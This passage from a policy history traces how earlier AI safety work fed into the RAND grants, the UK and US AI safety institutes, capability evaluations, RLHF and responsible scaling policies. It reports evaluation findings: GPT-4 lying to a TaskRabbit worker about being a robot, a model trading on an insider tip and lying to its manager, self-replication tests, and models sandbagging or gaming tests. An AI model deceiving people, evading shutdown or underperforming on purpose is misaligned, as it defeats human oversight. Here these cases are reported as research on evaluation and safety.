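| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Mostly the same uses as in October 2023 |

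The RAND grants in the table total $37 million, and all of them came after ChatGPT. The later ones appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), its 2025 successor and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Press and political accounts of the 2023 money differ because they count different grants. Politico's "more than $15 million" covers the April and May grants, while Cruz's $16 million matches the April and October ones. The three grants total $26 million, or about 7% of RAND's annual revenue. That is a lot for research on one subject, but not enough to make RAND dependent on a single donor, as CSET was.

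The money can't explain Matheny and Alstott's White House contacts, since both had worked there before it arrived. It also can't explain much of Alstott's licensing proposal, which he was already circulating by 19 April, the month of the first grant. Matheny's earlier work seems to have helped attract some of the funding. Open Philanthropy said it made its 2024 gift because it had been impressed with his work at the intelligence research agency, at CSET and in the White House, and it let him decide how to spend the money.

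RAND said the grants had no bearing on its recommendations, which is hard for outsiders to check. Even if that is true, the grants could have mattered by paying for staff and research during the months when the White House wanted advice, giving people more time to work on views they already held.

Other groups formed only in response to the surge of interest after ChatGPT. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had appeared in the city within months. Their success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the value of preparing early.

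### After the Biden administration

Relationships with one administration lost much of their value when the next took office. Trump revoked Biden's order and later that month issued another, which required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Cruz had already made RAND and Horizon political targets.

The people mostly stayed close to policy. Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner asked it for comment. In 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, but he left at the end of that year, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. Cruz's letter, written nine months later, still listed him as a member. Buchanan had left government. Pirate Wires' *Biden's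 AI Policy Team* found that most of Biden's other senior AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

### Britain

British researchers had less money and relied more on formal channels. The main academic groups were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Belfield worked. Researchers in this circle were sending written evidence to Parliament by 2016, when a House of Commons committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI. In 2018, researchers from both centres and several other organisations published a long report on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, dealt with government more directly. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a set of proposals on extreme risks including AI and engineered pandemics, and in 2022 it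 sent evidence to an official review of the country's computing needs.

The researchers' concern appeared in official strategy before ChatGPT. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence that is not aligned with human aims. This was an unusual statement for a government at the time, but it committed ministers to very little. The researchers' years of submissions may well have made the idea respectable in Whitehall, but without a documented link to that statement, the similarity alone doesn't show that they influenced the strategy.

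The idea didn't dominate British policy in early 2023, either. The government's AI white paper that March favoured light, "pro-innovation" regulation based on general principles. In August, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) noted the gap between that paper and the prime minister's frequent talk of safety, and blamed it on the lack of a clear, agreed account of the risks. Their guide, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, was published jointly by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. It gave ministers options that included better reporting by developers, a system for collecting incidents, and a ban on autonomous AI agents in control of critical infrastructure such as power supply.

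The guide came out after ChatGPT, but it contains a useful criticism of earlier work. Experts had been listing much the same dangers since at least 1972, including loss of control and cut-throat international competition. Janjeva and colleagues thought that AI developers had generally preferred to forecast risks and imagine technical solutions rather than propose policies that governments could use immediately. They also urged the government to invite people whom AI had already harmed to the coming summit at Bletchley, but the organisers mostly didn't follow this advice.

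British officials wanted people who had worked on AI safety, and some of them joined the government's new AI taskforce. By October 2023, Politico reported that researchers linked to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, however, closed in April 2024 after years of administrative trouble with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

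## From tests of dangerous capabilities to state testing institutes

The British taskforce wanted AI safety researchers largely because some of them had begun testing AI models for danger. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. In early 2023, a small team at a Californian nonprofit was one of very few groups outside the AI companies that had run one on a leading commercial model. By November, the British government had founded an institute to run such tests, and the US government had announced another.

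### How the tests work

Testers start from a harm and work out how a person using the model, or the model acting alone, could bring it about. They then break that route into tasks they can set without hurting anyone. For a cyberattack, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program and copying data off a machine. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by staff at AISI, the British institute, describes a common format called a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Marking is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

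The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, because a dangerous model can otherwise look harmless. A model that fails when simply asked to do a task may succeed with better instructions, a web browser, repeated attempts or extra training on similar problems. Testers may also have to get past the safeguards that make it refuse.

A score means little on its own, so testers compare it with the results of experts, novices or older models. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts who used AI in one such study had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

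Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the result. Ideally, the developer has set a threshold in advance, and if a model crosses it, the developer strengthens the safeguards, delays the release or cancels it. The people who ran the test rarely have the authority to make that decision.

### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running by copying itself to new computers, earning the money to pay for them and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's circle had long worried about this, and ARC Evals broke the worry down into specific tasks.

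In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it gave ARC early access as part of this effort. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could make more money, copy itself and become harder to stop.

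The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and running a phishing attack against a particular person. In the task that became famous, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. This result was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and did not have the final version, which OpenAI said was better in some relevant ways. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for this. ARC also ran the test on Anthropic's model, Claude, before its wider release.

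Late in 2023 the team left ARC and became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. By then the companies were also running such tests themselves. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that GPT-4o had failed all 100 trials of the company's own autonomous replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. The model also failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning tasks.

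### A plan for using the results

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) gave the fullest early account of what such tests were for. It distinguished a model's capabilities from its alignment, meaning whether it would use those capabilities harmfully. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread itself, which ARC was already testing. As a precaution, it suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

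Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test weaker models before a large training run, repeat the tests during it, and delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. Developers would test again before release and after major updates, and outside auditors would check their work. The paper also recommended that governments track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside testing, require audits of highly capable systems, and include the tests in the rules on releasing such systems.

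They acknowledged that the tests could go wrong in several ways. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so an early test would have underrated it. A model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Developers might train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. A badly run test of whether a model could spread itself might also allow it to do so.

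The paper came out six months after ChatGPT, so it doesn't count as groundwork, although its 21 authors had worked on these questions earlier. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy groups. At least four were soon advising or working with the British government: Christiano, Yoshua Bengio, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit.

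### Eleven weeks in Whitehall

When Ian Hogarth started as chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth started, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, which listed partners that anyone in AI safety would have known.

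Before the Bletchley summit, ARC Evals would help the taskforce assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The taskforce was working with Redwood Research and with Jeff Alstott's team at RAND, and it asked Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety to help it reach other scientists. Its new recruits included people who had worked at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Christiano and Bengio joined its advisory board, as did the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

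This is the clearest case of direct use so far. The government hired people from the field, and its official report named ARC Evals and cited the tests the team had already run for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) reported that the total rose from 3 to over 50 in those eleven weeks, and to 150 by the end of October. The measure is odd because fifty people with one year each would score the same as ten with five. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) gives a plainer figure of 23 technical researchers by February 2024.

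The taskforce surely saved time because ARC Evals and Redwood already existed, but the prime minister's support saved time too. It had £100 million, a promise from the leading companies to give it access to their models, and a director, Ollie Ilott, who had run Rishi Sunak's domestic private office. Some of the expertise also came from outside AI safety. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, led the work on hacking.

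On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce showed delegates its partners' findings, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) later published summaries. In METR's demonstration, an AI agent was told to steal a volunteer student's login details. It made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but it couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from. Redwood had one model write deliberately flawed code and a weaker model look for the flaws. The weaker model missed about half of them. Apollo Research, founded that year, put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about this to its manager.

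These were demonstrations for ministers and executives, and AISI said they were not robust evaluations. The insider-trading result came from a single invented scenario, so it did not show how often a model would trade on inside information in a real job.

### What AISI built

The taskforce became AISI at the summit. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its parent department gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. AISI would test models for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. The tests for loss of control would cover the ability to deceive human operators and to "autonomously replicate", which ARC had tested for in GPT-4.

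Nine companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before and after release, and by February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before release. Yann LeCun, who had not signed the extinction statement, welcomed the institute because he thought the field was full of "wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". Leung had joined from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind as a research director. Irving was best known for "debate", a 2018 proposal for supervising systems smarter than people by having two of them argue in front of a human judge.

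AISI's early results mostly concerned how easily models could be misused. Working with the company Faculty AI, it found that people could break models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting and get help with a task that had dangerous uses. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of leading models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The institute also had to fit its tests into the short time before a release, so it worked out three tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend one or two weeks trying harder to bring out the model's abilities. If the results are still worrying, experts may spend several weeks on further tests. At the time, AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards, because it didn't know how well a quick test predicts the result of a longer one.

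AISI built a software package called Inspect for writing and running the tests, and released it free of charge. By November 2024, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it, as Oliver Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year*. Through Inspect, AISI was sharing knowledge that had come into government from a few nonprofits. By then AISI had tested 16 models, and there were ten similar institutes around the world.

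### The American institute

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST. In April 2024 it named Christiano head of AI safety, despite reported objections from some NIST staff. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that matter to national security. This is also direct use of earlier work, since the government hired the founder of the organisation that had tested GPT-4. That same month, the American and British institutes agreed to make their testing compatible, and they ran several joint exercises before the end of the year.

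Both institutes were soon renamed without the word "safety". The British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI had studied bias in its first months. In one test, a model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when told that a teenager had affluent parents, and 13% of the time when told that a teenager with the same interests had less affluent parents.

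The Trump administration changed the American institute more, turning it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to using national security as a pretext for regulation. The center was to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess the AI systems of rival countries. Testing therefore continued under a hostile administration, although its stated purpose shifted towards American competitiveness.

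### Was there a playbook?

Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". This seems hard to reconcile with the taskforce's September 2023 statement that leading on AI safety "does not mean starting from scratch". The remark is also slightly surprising from Leung, who had helped write the May 2023 plan.

But that plan mainly covered tests and how developers should respond to them, and contained very little on how to run a government laboratory. Nobody had worked out how such a body should get access to a company's unreleased model, combine its test results with secret intelligence, or advise ministers on how to act on them. Even the tests were rough. AISI wrote in February 2024 that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

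Only some of the tests were modelled on earlier safety work. The work on loss of control came fairly directly from ARC and groups close to it. Capture-the-flag exercises came from computer security, and the design of uplift studies came from randomised trials. On biological and chemical weapons, the government had expertise and secret information that no AI nonprofit could match. Britain followed the first two of Shevlane and colleagues' proposals for governments by tracking dangerous capabilities and paying for outside testing. It did not require audits or make release depend on the results.

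Safety work done before 2023 gave the institutes many of their first staff and partners and one important family of tests. The government created the institution, funded it and made its arrangements with companies. The 2023 paper probably influenced AISI's wider programme, since the two match closely and Leung worked on both, but the work for that paper was done during the surge.

### What the institutes couldn't do

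AISI has no power to demand access to a model. When it was founded, the department said that the institute was not a regulator, that companies would share information voluntarily, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. In late 2024 the government still planned to establish it in law. Until a government does that, a company can decline a test, or offer an early version and a short deadline, as happened in milder form with ARC and GPT-4.

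The quality of elicitation is a harder problem, because more legal power wouldn't solve it. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out nearly everything a determined user could get from a model. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try the right things. AISI has since found that models can sometimes do badly on purpose when prompted to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

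It was also unclear what should happen when a model scored high. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a significant role in setting thresholds for severe risks. Later that year, AISI was still working out its own thresholds. It never certifies a model as safe, and it keeps its detailed methods and many results confidential to stop people from gaming the tests or learning from them how to do harm. These reasons are sensible, but the confidentiality leaves the public unable to tell whether a bad result changed anything.

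### Testing by 2026

AISI had tested more than 30 systems by October 2025, and it put the results together in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
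| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |

The last row uses METR's method, which rates a task by how long it would take a human expert. By this measure, the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish has doubled about every eight months. The first row is closest to ARC's original question. GPT-4 failed ARC's test, but two years later models were succeeding at more than half of AISI's version. The tasks are simplified, though, and AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted. The table stops in 2025, and newer models are more capable.

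METR has moved from testing single models to examining whole companies. It lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with work for AISI and technical help to the European AI Office. It has still criticized a company that gave it access. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and found in May 2026 that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to show much.

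Later that year, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The existence of a speed-up is much more certain than its size, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

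Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which may well be true, but METR had secured the right to say when a redaction affected its findings. METR had far better access than ARC had to GPT-4, though Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

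METR also used that access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could only publish this view, since it had no authority to make Anthropic act on it.

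On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a review by independent board members by then. The accord is nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026).

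This resembles the outside audits that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, but nobody has documented that their paper or METR's pilots influenced the accord. Companies have hired auditors for their accounts for well over a century, so the White House could have got the idea elsewhere. Reuters named no auditors and reported no penalty for missing the deadline. The value of the audits will depend heavily on terms the companies have not yet announced, including whether auditors can see unreleased models and publish unfavorable findings.

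## How AI companies used earlier safety research

Governments had to look outside for people who understood AI safety, but the leading AI companies already employed some. Companies treated two of these researchers' ideas very differently. They readily adopted a training method because it improved their products. The other idea was a written promise to hold back any model that became too dangerous, and a company that kept this promise could seriously hurt its business.

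### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a numerical reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. A poor formula can also be dangerous, because the program will pursue the reward even when that isn't what its makers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cited Bostrom and Russell on this danger and proposed learning the reward from people's preferences.

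Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip they preferred. A second program, the reward model, learned to give the clips scores that predicted these choices. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is:

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal scores mean that either attempt is equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of two points means the higher-scoring one has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the first program practises to earn high scores from the reward model, and people compare some of its latest attempts. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

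Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the basic approach of papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described three steps:

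1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt to train a reward model. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

The team called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples to follow. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

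InstructGPT's training had limited success as a safety measure. The model was somewhat less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less biased, and it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It had learned the preferences of a few dozen contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and the contractors agreed on only about three-quarters of comparisons.

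OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained ChatGPT "using the same methods as InstructGPT", with small changes to how it collected the data. Trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on these trainers, who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. The method generally has this weakness because it trains a model to produce what its raters like, even when they are wrong.

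OpenAI used earlier safety research directly when it trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It had employed many of the people who developed the method, and it named their work when it launched ChatGPT.

### Did safety research help cause the surge?

Many people in AI safety feared a commercial race to build increasingly powerful systems, and ChatGPT helped set one off between Microsoft and Google. If ChatGPT succeeded because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers had helped develop, then those researchers had helped start the race.

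Christiano defended the work on RLHF in early 2023. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He believed a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that someone would have used RLHF once it was worth enough money, and argued that doing it early let researchers move on sooner to more ambitious methods built from the same parts, such as debate. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

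His critics thought imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. They believed RLHF was much better at preventing appalling outputs, and a company's willingness to release a chatbot depends heavily on how rarely it produces them. They also doubted that others were about to do the same work. Apart from OpenAI, the main company using RLHF was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. One critic thought ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and made powerful AI arrive eight to sixteen weeks sooner. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened some users. The critics suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behavior as evidence for their view, though others blamed careless training.

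The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. Contractors preferred the full model to a version trained only on written answers about 73% of the time. But they were judging ordinary requests, and the dispute is largely about rare, embarrassing failures. The dates fit Christiano's account better, because Ouyang and colleagues published their method in March 2022 and the surge began only when OpenAI put a free chatbot online eight months later.

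RLHF probably made it easier to build a chatbot that a company would be willing to release, but it wasn't enough to cause the surge. Neither side's estimate in weeks is very reliable. Christiano thought safety-minded researchers could be criticized more strongly for helping to train large language models than for their work on RLHF.

### Promises to hold back dangerous models

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended, and warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax. The tax for RLHF was low. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training recovered most of the loss. Promising to stop developing a model could require a company to give up much more.

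*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by ARC Evals (now METR), set out a promise for AI developers to make. A developer would state which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, test for them regularly, and pause if the protections were no longer adequate. It would also let outsiders check that it was keeping the promise. For example, if a company found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it couldn't stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would also have to stop developing further models with such abilities.

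The idea appealed to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe would get a pause if the tests found warning signs, and those who thought the fears were exaggerated could carry on if the tests found none. The plan depended on good tests, and ARC Evals acknowledged that the science of testing was very new. Some readers worried that governments might treat these policies as a substitute for regulation, so ARC Evals revised the text in October 2023 to make clear that voluntary promises would not be enough.

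Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before ARC Evals published its proposal. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't yet useful enough to add much risk. Level 3 would require much stronger security, and Anthropic hadn't yet defined level 4. Anthropic said the scheme "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up.

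When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it drew directly on ARC Evals, a team that existed before ChatGPT. Anthropic thanked the team, credited it with originating the wider framework and called its expertise "instrumental" in designing the tests. The tests for self-replication and the biosafety levels also predated ChatGPT, but the policy itself was a quick response to the surge that followed, written by people who already had this earlier work to build on.

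### From company policy to law

Governments soon asked other companies for similar promises, and then began to write them into law.

| Date | Text | What companies must do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Test models before release, protect their weights and label AI-generated audio and images | Voluntary |
| Autumn 2023 | Policies for the Bletchley summit | Publish their practices in nine areas | Voluntary |
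| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Set limits on severe risks, and don't develop or release a model that can't be kept within them | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Write and follow a safety framework for the most capable models | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Law, in force since January 2026 |
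| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents | Law, taking effect in January 2027 |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments. They promised, among other things, to test whether models could copy themselves, as ARC had already done for OpenAI and Anthropic. No public record shows who proposed that promise, so its similarity to ARC's tests doesn't establish that ARC's work influenced it. Anthropic acknowledged that its level 2 measures overlapped heavily with what it had promised the White House.

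The British government collected policies from the same seven companies for the Bletchley summit. Its web page, *Policy Updates* (2023), repeats several themes from the July White House commitments, such as red-teaming and the security of model weights. But the first item for every company is "responsible capability scaling", which wasn't among those commitments. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech, and her department's taskforce was working with ARC Evals. The government was therefore probably using ARC Evals' work, although the responsible scaling proposal itself dates from 2023.

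Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI had already published a draft framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit.

Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, which it called a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes one way he encourages it. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His approach may well work, but governments were asking for the same policies, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example helped them spread.

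California's law, SB 53, also has a documented connection with responsible scaling. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, was promoting the idea in September 2023, a year before the governor vetoed his first AI safety bill, SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Both laws are therefore probable uses, though New York's connection is indirect, through California's law.

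SB 53 made companies' voluntary frameworks enforceable but let the companies decide most of what they contain. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can legally weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

### How the promises held up

At first, the policies led Anthropic and OpenAI to add protections, though neither company had to stop selling a product. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its own framework and added safeguards.

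The promise to pause was harder to keep. ARC Evals anticipated this in 2023 and suggested letting a company continue if its rivals were taking unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Companies were more willing to adopt this exception than to make the admission. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found a similar provision in Anthropic's proposals and counted it as a relaxation of commitments.

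Mengesha also compared companies' warning systems: Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each company defined its own triggers and named the people who would decide what to do. But their plans treated each type of danger separately and didn't explain how companies would coordinate in a crisis. If a model escaped its developer's control, the people who needed to cooperate might not have discussed how beforehand.

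On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called it the most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its models outgrew its safety measures. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and rules for regular risk reports with some outside review.

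The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that if the promise had always depended on competitors doing the same, the original policy could have said so. This criticism is fair because, although Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the policy was an early version and would change, readers could reasonably have expected it to change the details and keep the promise to pause.

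Anthropic has also revised the thresholds themselves, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers updates to those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that a document dated one day earlier said the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic based its decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. But deciding whether the threshold has been met takes a lot of judgement, and Anthropic makes that decision as well as writing and revising the threshold.

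Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei also called for laws that would require audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI could improve itself, though he still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic chose to do part of what it had promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February. That promise covered training, however, and a pause in general release still lets the company train stronger models and use them itself.

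## Computing power as a trigger for regulation

Anthropic can judge whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds only by studying what the model does, so it can't judge before the model exists. Regulators wanted something they could check earlier, without relying on a company's judgement. Several chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

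### Why researchers looked at chips

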